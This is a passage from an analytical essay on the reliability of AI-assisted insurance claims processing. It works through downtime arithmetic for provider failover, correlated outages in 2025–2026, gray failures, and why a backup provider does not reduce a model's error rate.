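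The same log supports automatic failover. On November 8, Anthropic's service was disrupted from 8:18 to 8:32 a.m. UTC, and the company posted its first notice at 8:28 (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who waited for that notice before switching providers could have avoided only the last four minutes of the outage. A router that monitors its own request errors could have switched almost immediately.

### From percentages to hours

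Suppose providers A and B are each available 99.5% of the time, close to the Claude API's figure for August. A year has 8,760 hours, so A alone would be down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year.

If providers A and B are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, B is down for 0.5% of A's downtime. Both are therefore down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 0.22 hours a year, or about 13 minutes.

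This assumes that the switch always works. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> be the shares of time for which A and B are down, and let *c* be the share of A's downtime during which the router successfully moves requests to B. The insurer gets no answer when A is down and the switch fails, or when A is down and the switch works but B is down as well:

downtime per year = *u*<sub>A</sub> × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *u*<sub>B</sub>] × 8,760 hours

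If failover works 95% of the time, this gives 0.005 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) × 8,760, or about 2.4 hours.

| Arrangement | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 43.8 hours |
| Two providers, failover works 80% of the time | 8.9 hours |
| Two providers, failover works 95% of the time | 2.4 hours |
| Two providers, failover works 99% of the time | 39 minutes |
| Two providers, failover always works | 13 minutes |

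Even mediocre failover removes most of the downtime. When 95% of switches succeed, failed switches cause about 2.2 of the remaining 2.4 hours of downtime a year, and simultaneous outages cause only about 12 minutes. Replacing B with a provider that is up 99.9% of the time would cut downtime by 10 minutes a year, while raising the success rate of the switch to 99% would cut it by an hour and three-quarters. A third provider could remove at most the 12 minutes, unless it also made the switch more reliable.

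The insurer should therefore focus on testing the switch. Sending a small share of real requests to B every day would reveal an expired key or a rejected setting, but only a planned switch of all traffic would show whether the insurer's rate limit with B is too low for a full day's claims.

Slow switching has the same effect as unreliable switching. Suppose A's 43.8 hours of downtime consist of about 22 two-hour outages, and an employee needs 15 minutes to notice each one and change the settings by hand. The insurer then loses about 5.5 hours a year waiting for requests to be switched to B.

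The 13-minute estimate also assumes that the providers fail independently, and the daily pattern of outages weakens that assumption. Chu and colleagues found that incidents at all the services peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. As an extreme case, suppose all of A's and B's downtime fell at random within the same 40 office hours each week. A full week is 4.2 times as long as that, so the expected overlap would grow by the same factor, to about 55 minutes a year. A cause that took down both providers at once could add far more.

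### When a company withdraws a model

Endpoints also become unavailable when providers retire old models, which they do regularly and usually with notice. If the insurer misses the notice, failover can hide the retirement, just as it can hide an expired key, and the insurer ends up relying on the backup alone without having decided to.

A provider may also stop serving one customer. Cursor, a programming tool, offers its users models from several companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on August 28, 2026 that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and it proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

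Having other suppliers limited the threat to Cursor from OpenAI's decision to pull its models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. He also said Cursor was talking to OpenAI about a solution, while Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor.

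Users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models also had options. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could install OpenAI's own coding extension in Cursor or enter an access key from their own OpenAI account. The key would work only for some features and would not cover autocomplete or background agents, for example.

A withdrawal of this kind does not appear in any uptime figure. OpenAI's status page could show 100% uptime while a customer without a contract had no access. Using the same model through two providers may not help if the developer withdrawing it controls access at both.

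Withdrawal is easier to handle than a breakdown because notice gives the insurer time to test B on old claims before relying on it. But A will not come back, so the insurer has no backup once B takes over. With the numbers above, its expected downtime returns to 43.8 hours a year, or about 3.7 hours a month until it signs up another provider.

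## Why separate providers sometimes fail together

The estimate of 13 minutes a year assumed that A and B fail independently. On September 3, 2026, Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours and 46 minutes, which is more overlap than that rate would produce in twelve years. ChatGPT was also down for part of that morning.

Separate providers can fail together because they run in the same data center, because they depend on the same cloud or network service, or because customers who leave one provider overload the next. Sometimes unrelated outages coincide by chance. A broken router on the customer's side looks much the same to the customer, since it cuts off every provider at once.

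### The morning of September 3, 2026

The times below are in Pacific time. They come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

| Service | Period | Length | Cause the company gave |
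|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (apps, API, Claude Code, Cowork) | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (apps, API, Grok on X) | 6:30 to 10:07 a.m. | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its compute center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. | 34 min | A routing error |

The last row is the most generous interpretation of OpenAI's problems that morning. OpenAI's status page recorded a further period of errors, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows the incident open for 1 hour and 57 minutes, until 9:55. Ticong calculates that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, counting OpenAI as down from 7:43 until Claude recovered. If only the routing error counts, the three overlapped for 34 minutes.

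It is doubtful whether Gemini also failed. The OECD listed it among the services that failed, and users reported errors, but Google never confirmed an outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google Cloud's incident history has no Gemini event for that day. Google did report trouble with newly created API keys, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Customers who already had a key could probably have used Gemini as a backup, but keys created that morning might not have worked.

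Some Claude models also kept working. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) reported that Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed unaffected. By 8:25, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, according to Anthropic's updates, which IsDown copied in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

Organizations with several suppliers still had trouble. IBTimes Australia reports that Cursor blamed its disruption on the problems at Grok and Claude. Duke University's IT office, which supports both OpenAI's services and Claude, logged problems with both in Duke University's *AI* (2026). The office described the OpenAI problem as affecting any application that relies on OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI listed only parts of ChatGPT and Codex as affected. So it is unclear how an insurer using OpenAI's API would have fared, but one with Claude as model A and Grok as model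 B would certainly have been stuck.

### A data center with two tenants

After the Memphis outage, SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, apologized to its users and its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) points out that the company didn't name those partners or explain what went wrong.

ITPro reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, in a deal worth billions of dollars. Since that deal, Claude and Grok have both relied on SpaceX for data center capacity, though a customer might well have chosen them as a diverse pair because they are rivals.

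The timing and Anthropic's phrase "infrastructure issue" both fit a shared cause, but Anthropic has not said that Memphis was involved. According to the status pages, Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, and Claude recovered about 50 minutes earlier. These differences don't rule Memphis out, because status-page times are approximate and Anthropic may have been able to move some of its work to infrastructure it uses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IsDown's summary mentions "overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of capacity, but software wrote that summary, and Anthropic's updates beneath it don't mention them.

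OpenAI has no comparable tie to Memphis. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally, though big cloud and network companies had been the first suspects. CircleID concludes that the timing could be a coincidence or could reflect a dependency that doesn't appear on public status pages.

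Suppose three providers each have 22 two-hour outages a year, as A did in the earlier example. If the outages fall at random times, a given pair of providers will be down together roughly once every four and a half years, and all three roughly once every 600 years. If all the outages fall within the same 40 office hours each week, a given pair will overlap about once a year and all three about once every 34 years. Three unrelated failures in one morning would therefore be rare, though less rare than these figures suggest, because there are more than three providers and any three failing together would have made headlines.

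If an outage in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's failure has to be a coincidence. On the same assumptions, the chance that an OpenAI outage would overlap a three-hour Memphis outage during office hours is about 1 in 20. This explanation is much more plausible, but it remains a guess until Anthropic confirms or denies it.

IBTimes Australia found the next day that none of the three companies had published a detailed explanation. OpenAI has since marked its incident "Write-up published". The only cause OpenAI gave the press was the routing error.

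### Shared cloud and network services

Most AI providers depend on suppliers they don't control, even when they have their own data centers. OpenAI's outage on July 23, 2026, two days before the one on July 25, is a well-documented example. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to an infrastructure provider that mistakenly removed network routes during routine maintenance. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depend on then failed or timed out. Service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific, but then the provider's automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a network) started dropping traffic too. ChatGPT, the API and Codex did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m., almost seven hours after the trouble began.

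OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but it was very probably Microsoft. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) describes a failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud that began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific. Microsoft had finished reversing the cause by 11:26, and OpenAI gives the same two times for its own incident. Azure's maintenance system was supposed to check that at least one of two redundant network paths stayed healthy. A bug marked extra devices as part of the maintenance job, and the system removed routes from those too. Computers inside the region could still reach each other, but traffic could not get in or out.

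At least 19 other services had outages that they linked to Azure's, and 16 of them still had open incidents after Azure declared that it had recovered. OpenAI took another hour and three-quarters to recover. Azure's own downtime of just under five hours therefore understates how much the fault disrupted its customers' users.

This matters for backups like the one Salesforce keeps on Azure for OpenAI's models, because on July 23 the primary and backup routes could both have relied on the same damaged network, depending on the region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers of its OpenAI service choose between regional, data-zone and global deployments, and this choice affects whether Microsoft can route their requests through other regions. A customer tied to West US would have been much worse off than one with a global deployment.

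In October 2025, an error at one of Anthropic's suppliers set off a two-and-a-half-hour disruption of Claude's apps and API. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* says that the error exposed an unexpected issue in Anthropic's own infrastructure, which affected availability and recovery times. AI companies that share a supplier can fail together, but how long each stays down also depends on its own engineering. Another company with the same supplier might have had a shorter outage or none.

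Three larger failures followed that autumn, and the companies responsible published the causes:

- **Amazon Web Services, October 20, 2025.** A fault in the automated management of DNS records made one of Amazon's databases unreachable in its Virginia region. Many other services there depended on that database. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down.
- **Microsoft Azure, October 29, 2025.** A faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to websites and applications. Microsoft's own products, including its Copilot assistant, had problems.
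- **Cloudflare, November 18, 2025.** A file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots doubled in size and exceeded a limit in its software, which then failed across its network. People had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude.

The Cloudflare failure is the clearest example of rivals losing service to one confirmed cause. The fault was in the network between users and the two companies' computers, while the computers and the models running on them had no faults. That network is easy to leave out when comparing two AI companies.

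### Demand that moves to the rivals

A provider can also fail because a rival has failed. When one service goes down, its users try another, which may not have enough capacity for them.

When one provider fails, the traffic that moves to another can overload it. For example, if A normally handles 60 requests a second and B handles 20 with a maximum of 25, moving a tenth of A's traffic to B raises B's load to 26, and B has to reject some requests. If customers' software retries every rejected request, B's load rises further. Something similar happened inside Microsoft's OpenAI service in Sweden on September 29, 2026. According to Microsoft, a software deployment cleared stored data at a busy time of day, and traffic to one internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Retries then added to the load. The incident lasted almost six hours.

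Automatic failover could make such a surge more abrupt. A person who finds ChatGPT down may take a few minutes to try Claude, or may just wait, whereas routers switch within seconds. Thousands of routers may also be set to use the same primary provider and the same backup. So failover that works in one customer's test could fail during a real outage, when many customers switch to the same backup at once.

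There is little evidence that separate AI companies have failed together. The usual example is June 4, 2024, when Claude and Perplexity went down during a ChatGPT outage. OpenAI (2024) traced its own failure to a connection pooling service, which keeps database connections open so that many programs can share them. The service sent surges of traffic that made a database unavailable. ChatGPT was down from 11:49 p.m. Pacific on June 3 to 4:10 a.m., and again from 7:14 to 10:07 a.m. During the second outage, OpenAI had to block all traffic to ChatGPT before it could bring up a replacement database.

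This explains why ChatGPT failed but not why the other two did. Press reports suggested that people who couldn't use ChatGPT had overloaded its rivals. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reports that Perplexity's site showed an over-capacity message, which fits that theory. Claude's site showed a page-rendering error, which could have had many causes. Claude was also back by 9:10 a.m. Pacific, about an hour before ChatGPT. That doesn't rule out an overload, since Anthropic might have added capacity. Neither company explained in its public messages where any extra traffic came from.

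Users on X proposed the same explanation for the outages of September 3, 2026. They said people had moved to ChatGPT because Claude and Grok were down, and had overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, not a lack of capacity. A surge in traffic might have exposed that error, but no public evidence shows that it did.

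During another ChatGPT outage, however, Claude and Gemini saw small increases in traffic and mostly stayed stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. Displaced demand seems to be a risk for a backup with little spare capacity, but a ChatGPT outage doesn't always cause outages at rival providers.

### The router itself

Every request from the insurer passes through its router. If the router stops, the insurer loses access to both A and B, even if both providers are working.

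A router that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. With failover that works 95% of the time, the insurer's two providers left 2.4 hours of downtime, assuming they fail independently. Adding the router brings the total to about 11 hours, most of it caused by the router itself. That is still far less than the 43.8 hours with A alone, so the router is worth having unless it fails almost as often as a provider does. But beyond a certain point, improving the router reduces downtime more than improving B.

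A router sold as an online service can fail along with its vendor's cloud, which may also be A's cloud. A router that the insurer runs itself depends on the insurer's servers, network and staff. In both cases, one bad configuration change can break the path to every model. A similar intermediary, a pooling service also meant to make a system run more smoothly, caused OpenAI's database failure in June 2024.

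Health checks can make an outage worse. In the Swedish incident, Microsoft's software checked the health of each copy of a service partly by testing whether it could connect to a database. When the copies ran out of network connections, they failed the check and restarted automatically, which left fewer copies to do the work. Microsoft ended the outage by removing the database test from the health check. Similarly, a router that tests A and B over one faulty network connection may mark both as down and stop sending requests to either, even if another route to them is open.

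A security breach can also cut off several providers at once. A router usually stores the access keys for all the providers it uses. If an attacker obtains those keys, the insurer has to cancel them all and has no service from A or B until it installs new ones.

The insurer can limit these risks by having its application call A directly when the router doesn't respond, using a separate key stored elsewhere. This direct route wouldn't need any of the router's features. It would only have to work for a few hours, but somebody would have to test it occasionally.

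### What shared causes add to the estimate

Reliability engineers correct for common causes with a simple model, the beta-factor model, which splits each provider's downtime into a part due to shared causes and a part due to its own. As before, *u* is the fraction of time each provider is down, and *β* is the fraction of that downtime due to causes that take down both.

Shared causes then account for a share *βu* of all time, and both providers are down for all of it. Each provider is also down on its own for a share (1 − *β*)*u*, and these separate outages overlap only by chance. The total is approximately:

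joint downtime = *βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)²

With *u* = 0.5% and *β* = 10%, the first term is 0.0005, or 4.4 hours a year. The second is 0.0045², or about 11 minutes. Together they add up to about 4.6 hours, compared with 13 minutes if the providers failed independently.

| Share of downtime from common causes (*β*) | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
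| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 20% | 8.9 hours |
| 100% | 43.8 hours |

Shared causes outweigh chance overlap once *β* exceeds roughly *u*, which is only half a percent here. *β* reaches that level if B is down for the same reason as A during just one of every 200 hours that A is down.

The 10% is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured value for AI providers. If Memphis did cause Claude's outage on September 3, one such morning a year would mean that Claude shared 2.8 of its roughly 44 hours of yearly downtime with Grok, a *β* of about 6%. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs shared only one outage day in Chu and colleagues' records, which suggests a lower value, since a *β* of 10% would have led to about four. But one shared day is too little data to rule out 10%, and the records end long before Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX.

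Common causes also change which improvements reduce downtime most. With failover that works 95% of the time, the insurer's downtime rises from 2.4 to about 6.5 hours a year when *β* is 10%. Raising the success rate to 99% would save about 1.6 hours, and halving *β* would save about 2.1. Testing the switch is still worthwhile and probably cheaper than halving *β*, but it can't help when no other provider is working.

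If a third provider depends on the same network service as the other two, it removes at most the 11 minutes of chance overlap and none of the 4.4 hours due to the shared cause. One that runs on different infrastructure, perhaps a smaller model on the insurer's own computers, could remove nearly all of that time. The insurer could also let claims wait or have its handlers draft the answers themselves, which doesn't depend on any cloud service.

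### What a customer can check

The insurer can start by checking where each endpoint runs. Cloud companies usually let customers choose a region or a type of deployment, so the insurer can avoid putting A and B in the same one. If it buys directly from a model's developer, it may have to ask which clouds and regions serve its requests and whether the developer can reroute those requests during an outage.

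Customers can identify some of the larger suppliers from announced deals. Anyone who had read about the Colossus 1 lease could have known before September that Claude and Grok might share a site. These checks go out of date quickly, though. An insurer that checked Anthropic's suppliers in early 2026 would have missed the lease, so it makes sense to repeat the check and to ask for a contract term that requires notice of major changes.

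The insurer also needs a contract for capacity at B, its backup, because a generous rate limit doesn't guarantee that B will have room for the insurer's requests. Some providers sell reserved capacity for a fixed fee. The insurer should ask whether the reservation still holds when another provider fails and demand jumps, and whether it covers all of the insurer's traffic or only the small share that B normally gets.

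Customers also depend on what providers choose to tell them, which is often very little. OpenAI referred to "an infrastructure provider", Anthropic to an "upstream provider" and SpaceXAI to its "compute partners", without naming them. According to BTW Media, OpenAI disclosed neither the supplier nor the region during the July incident. BTW Media also notes that the company responsible under a contract may not be the one with technical control. Providers don't normally publish how much of a model's capacity comes from each supplier, or which data center handled a particular request. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause for overlapping failures, companies can't accurately judge how likely they are to recur.

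The insurer can collect some evidence by sending a short test request to A and B every minute, both through the router and directly. After a year, it would know how many minutes the two were down together and how often the router was at fault. A low number of shared minutes would be only mildly reassuring, because a cause that takes down both providers for five hours once every three years would probably not have shown up yet.

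## Why failover does not catch a wrong answer

Sending a test request every minute would give the insurer a good record of Monday's outage but would not reveal Tuesday's wrong refusal, because A answered every request on Tuesday. The number of wrong drafts depends on which model answers each claim and how often that model is wrong.

### The error rate of a router

Suppose A is wrong on a share *e*<sub>A</sub> of claims, B is wrong on a share *e*<sub>B</sub>, and the router sends a share *f* of claims to B. Each handler gets one model's answer, so the overall error rate is a weighted average:

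error rate = (1 − *f*) × *e*<sub>A</sub> + *f* × *e*<sub>B</sub>

If A is wrong on 5% of claims, B is wrong on 8% and 1% of claims go to B, the overall error rate is 5.03%. Out of 100,000 claims, A drafts 99,000 and gets 4,950 wrong, while B drafts 1,000 and gets 80 wrong.

The average lies between the two models' rates, and because so few claims go to B, it stays very close to A's. Even if B never made a mistake, the average would only fall to 4.95%. If B is clearly more accurate than A, the insurer should make B its first choice, which would improve accuracy far more than keeping B in reserve.

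B's error rate in the formula should be its rate on the claims it receives. If outages happen at random, those are ordinary claims. But if the operator has also set the router to send B any claim too long for A, B gets an unusually large share of long claims and may make more errors on them.

Failover slightly increases the number of wrong drafts. Without B, 1,000 of the 100,000 claims would have had no draft. With B, the handlers get 920 more correct drafts and 80 more wrong ones. This is worthwhile unless a wrong draft does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong draft probably doesn't do that much harm when a handler reads every draft, but it might in a system that refuses claims automatically.

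### Why different mistakes are not enough

The formula has no term for how often A and B are wrong about the same claim. The table keeps the earlier error rates and varies only this overlap. The last column shows what the insurer could achieve if both models drafted every claim and a judge always picked a correct draft when there was one.

| Overlap between the models' errors | Both wrong | Error rate with failover | Error rate with a perfect judge |
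|---|---|---|---|
| They never misread the same claim | 0% | 5.03% | 0% |
| They overlap only by chance | 0.4% | 5.03% | 0.4% |
| B misreads every claim that A misreads | 5% | 5.03% | 5% |

Failover removes no wrong drafts, because B never receives the claims that A has answered. Behavioral diversity could, in the best case, remove every wrong draft.

The bottom row shows that a judge isn't enough either, because if both models misread the claim, even a perfect judge has no correct draft to pick. The insurer therefore needs models that make different mistakes and a way to notice when A is wrong. Finding where real pairs of models fall between these rows requires measurement.

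### A fault that the user sees and the monitor does not

Engineers who run large cloud systems use the term "gray failures" for faults that get past automatic repair. *Gray Failure* (2017) describes incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud in which a component was faulty but the software monitoring it detected no fault. Huang, Guo and colleagues report in the paper that gray failures were behind most of the cloud incidents they had seen.

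The gray failure model consists of a system and the apps that use it, which can be programs or people. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health, and a reactor uses that information to make repairs. Gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy, so the reactor makes no repairs.

In one type of incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, for example because of a faulty driver. The software for detecting broken machines relied on heartbeats, which are regular signals that a machine is running. These kept arriving because they took a local route that avoided the faulty connection. Recovery began only after a user complained.

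The insurer's router is both the observer and the reactor, and the handlers are the app. The router counts errors and timeouts and switches providers when there are too many.

| | Router detects no fault | Router detects a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Handler notices no fault** | Normal operation, or a wrong draft that nobody has noticed | The router switches before the handler is affected |
| **Handler notices a fault** | Gray failure: the draft is visibly bad, but the router keeps using A | An outage like Monday's, which failover covers |

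Huang and colleagues do not count the top left cell as a failure. That makes sense for a slow disk, which does little harm if no user notices it, but a handler can believe a wrong refusal and send it to the customer. Tuesday's mistake therefore starts in the top left cell and becomes a gray failure only if the handler doubts the draft or the customer appeals.

Gray failures in cloud systems also tend to get worse until the observer notices them. For example, a program that slowly leaks memory eventually crashes. But a misreading of an exclusion clause can remain unchanged for years without producing an error code.

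Adding redundancy can make gray failures more harmful. Data centers use several core switches to pass traffic between servers, so that traffic can go around a switch that stops. But if a switch stays up and silently drops some data, traffic usually keeps flowing through it. When a request needs replies from *m* servers and there are *n* core switches, the chance that it uses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With 4 switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%. One bad switch then delays almost every request, and each added switch is one more that could fail this way.

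Something similar could happen if the insurer spread its work over several endpoints instead of keeping B in reserve. Suppose the assistant handles each claim in ten steps, the router picks one of four endpoints at random for each step, and each endpoint has a 1% chance of silently malfunctioning on a given day. About 3.7% of claims would then pass through a faulty endpoint, compared with 1% if the insurer used only one. Fewer steps would go wrong in each affected claim, but one bad step may be enough to spoil the answer.

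### Six weeks of degraded answers from Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case at an AI provider, in which three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | What happened | Models affected | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests went to servers set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix deployed September 4 and rolled out everywhere by September 18 |
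| Corrupted output | A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Dropped tokens | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

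The misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one. Anthropic gave no comparable shares for the corrupted output or the dropped tokens.

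The dropped tokens show how answers can get worse even when the model hasn't changed. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to draw up that list, and under certain conditions the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related fault hid this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

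Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, it announced that it had identified the root causes, according to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). In the outage of November 8, 2026, Anthropic posted its first public notice after ten minutes.

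Anthropic checked quality with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it released changes to small groups of users first. But the evaluations didn't pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

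A customer would have had just as much trouble noticing. Suppose that A is normally wrong on 5% of claims and, pessimistically, that every misrouted request produces a wrong draft. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the error rate rises to about 5.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer would have to check more than 5,000 drafts. At the worst hour's misrouting rate, checking about 20 drafts would have been enough.

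A second provider of the same model could have supplied better answers. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither platform had the corrupted output or the dropped tokens. So buying one model from two providers can protect against faults in how one of them runs it, but does little against the model's own mistakes.

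Failover would probably not have used that protection. The postmortem describes degraded answers, not error codes or timeouts, so nothing would have triggered a router to switch away from Anthropic's API. For weeks, customers with an Amazon contract could have gotten better answers there, but they had no automatic signal to switch.

### What analysts and financial supervisors recommend

After the outages of September 3, 2026, Forrester's Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies should treat AI availability as a resilience issue and adopt multi-model strategies, fallback workflows and continuity plans. This is good advice about availability, but he was discussing only downtime and its harms, such as lost revenue and delayed decisions. A company that adopts a multi-model strategy on this advice could easily assume that its answers have become safer too.

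Financial supervisors have gone further in separating the two problems, because they worry about many firms making the same mistake at once. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists disruption of a provider's service, concentration among providers and "homogeneous behaviours and correlated outcomes" as separate risks. The separation isn't complete, because all three appear under one heading about third parties. Poor or deteriorating AI performance has its own heading.

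The Financial Stability Board's draft also recommends different remedies for disruption and performance. It recommends alternative providers, or doing the work by hand, for "disruption or termination", and assessments, testing and ongoing monitoring for performance.

One of its examples is an insurance company much like ours, which uses a language model to help process claims and worries that the model will invent answers. The company supplies the model with its own insurance documents, gives only some of its claims staff access, has qualified people check the output before anyone uses it, and sends no output directly to customers. None of these measures involves a backup provider. In another example, a lender runs a new machine-learning model alongside its old one and compares the results. Having two models gives the lender some protection against errors because it uses both on the same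 cases.

The board published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. The changes reported in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mostly concern AI agents. For example, under the guidance, firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. These measures give a person the chance to question an answer, which failover does not.

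The Bank of England makes a similar distinction. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists operational risk from AI providers and the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions as two of the four areas that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors. The other two are the use of AI in financial markets and cyber threats.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that, in core decisions, common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. This could happen while every firm's systems were running without interruption. Breeden describes separate work simulating when AI trading agents in markets might start to behave alike.

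The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop that contrasted two ways trouble could spread. A provider outage could spread disruption visibly within minutes, whereas correlated errors could spread slowly from firm to firm and might become apparent only when somebody compares the firms. The Consortium is a group of industry and other experts that the Bank runs with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and these are its members' views, not Bank policy.

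Comparing firms matters because an insurer can't tell from its own records that its rivals are misreading the same clause. Its refusals may even look more credible if every other insurer refuses the same kind of claim.

The conclusion that a backup provider leaves the error rate unchanged comes from the arithmetic. It isn't explicit in any of these documents, but the remedies the supervisors chose are consistent with it.

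### Adding a quality check to the router

The insurer could add a quality check to its router. Software or another model would examine each of A's drafts before the handler sees it. If a draft failed the check, the router would send the claim to B, just as it would if A had returned an error code. With such a check, Tuesday's customer might have received the right answer.

Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that cloud systems measure several signs of health and send test traffic that imitates what users do. They compare a heartbeat monitor to a doctor who takes only the pulse. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

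But the check is a second mechanism, and it can be weak even when failover works perfectly. Suppose the check catches a share *d* of A's wrong drafts, and B is also wrong on a share *s* of the claims it then receives. Leaving outages and false alarms aside:

error rate = *e*<sub>A</sub> × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *s*]

This has the same form as the formula for downtime with two providers, except that the check replaces the switch. When A makes a mistake, the insurer gets a wrong answer if the check misses it or if B also makes a mistake.

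| Wrong drafts the check catches (*d*) | Share of those claims B also gets wrong (*s*) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as with failover alone | Any | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 0% | 2% |

False alarms make the result slightly worse, because B will get some claims wrong that A got right. If the check also rejects 5% of A's correct drafts at random, the 2.9% becomes about 3.2%, assuming B is still wrong on 8% of claims overall.

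For outages, the equivalent of *d* can easily be above 95%, because an error code is hard to miss. A wrong draft comes with no error code, so the check may need to interpret the policy about as well as A was supposed to. A vendor's router also can't have every customer's criteria for a correct answer, much as Huang and colleagues concluded that a cloud can't measure everything its users observe. The insurer would have to supply at least some of those criteria itself.

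Much of the benefit doesn't require a second provider. If a check catches a wrong refusal, the router could send the claim to a person instead of to B. An insurer with one provider and a good check may send out fewer wrong answers than one with five providers and no check.

The two mechanisms also need separate tests. The insurer can test failover by blocking its connection to A for an hour. To test the check, it has to submit drafts it knows are wrong and count how many pass.

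## How often different companies' models make the same mistakes

The more often B repeats A's mistakes, the less the insurer gains by sending B the claims whose drafts failed the check. Most of the evidence on how often models share mistakes comes from multiple-choice exams, where researchers can compare the answers of hundreds of models automatically.

### A way to count shared mistakes

Suppose the insurer turns 1,000 old claims into exam questions, each with four options: pay in full, pay up to a limit, refuse because the leak was gradual, or refuse because the customer reported it too late. Only one option is right. If two models both answer a question wrong, and each picks among the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. With ten options per question, they would match a ninth of the time.

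In this invented example, model A gets 50 questions wrong. Model B gets 30 of those 50 wrong too, and on 18 of those 30 it picks the same wrong option as model A.

| B's answer on A's 50 mistakes | Questions | What a handler comparing the two answers would see |
|---|---|---|
| The right option | 20 | A conflict in which one answer is right |
| A different wrong option | 12 | A conflict in which neither answer is right |
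| The same wrong option | 18 | Two matching wrong answers |

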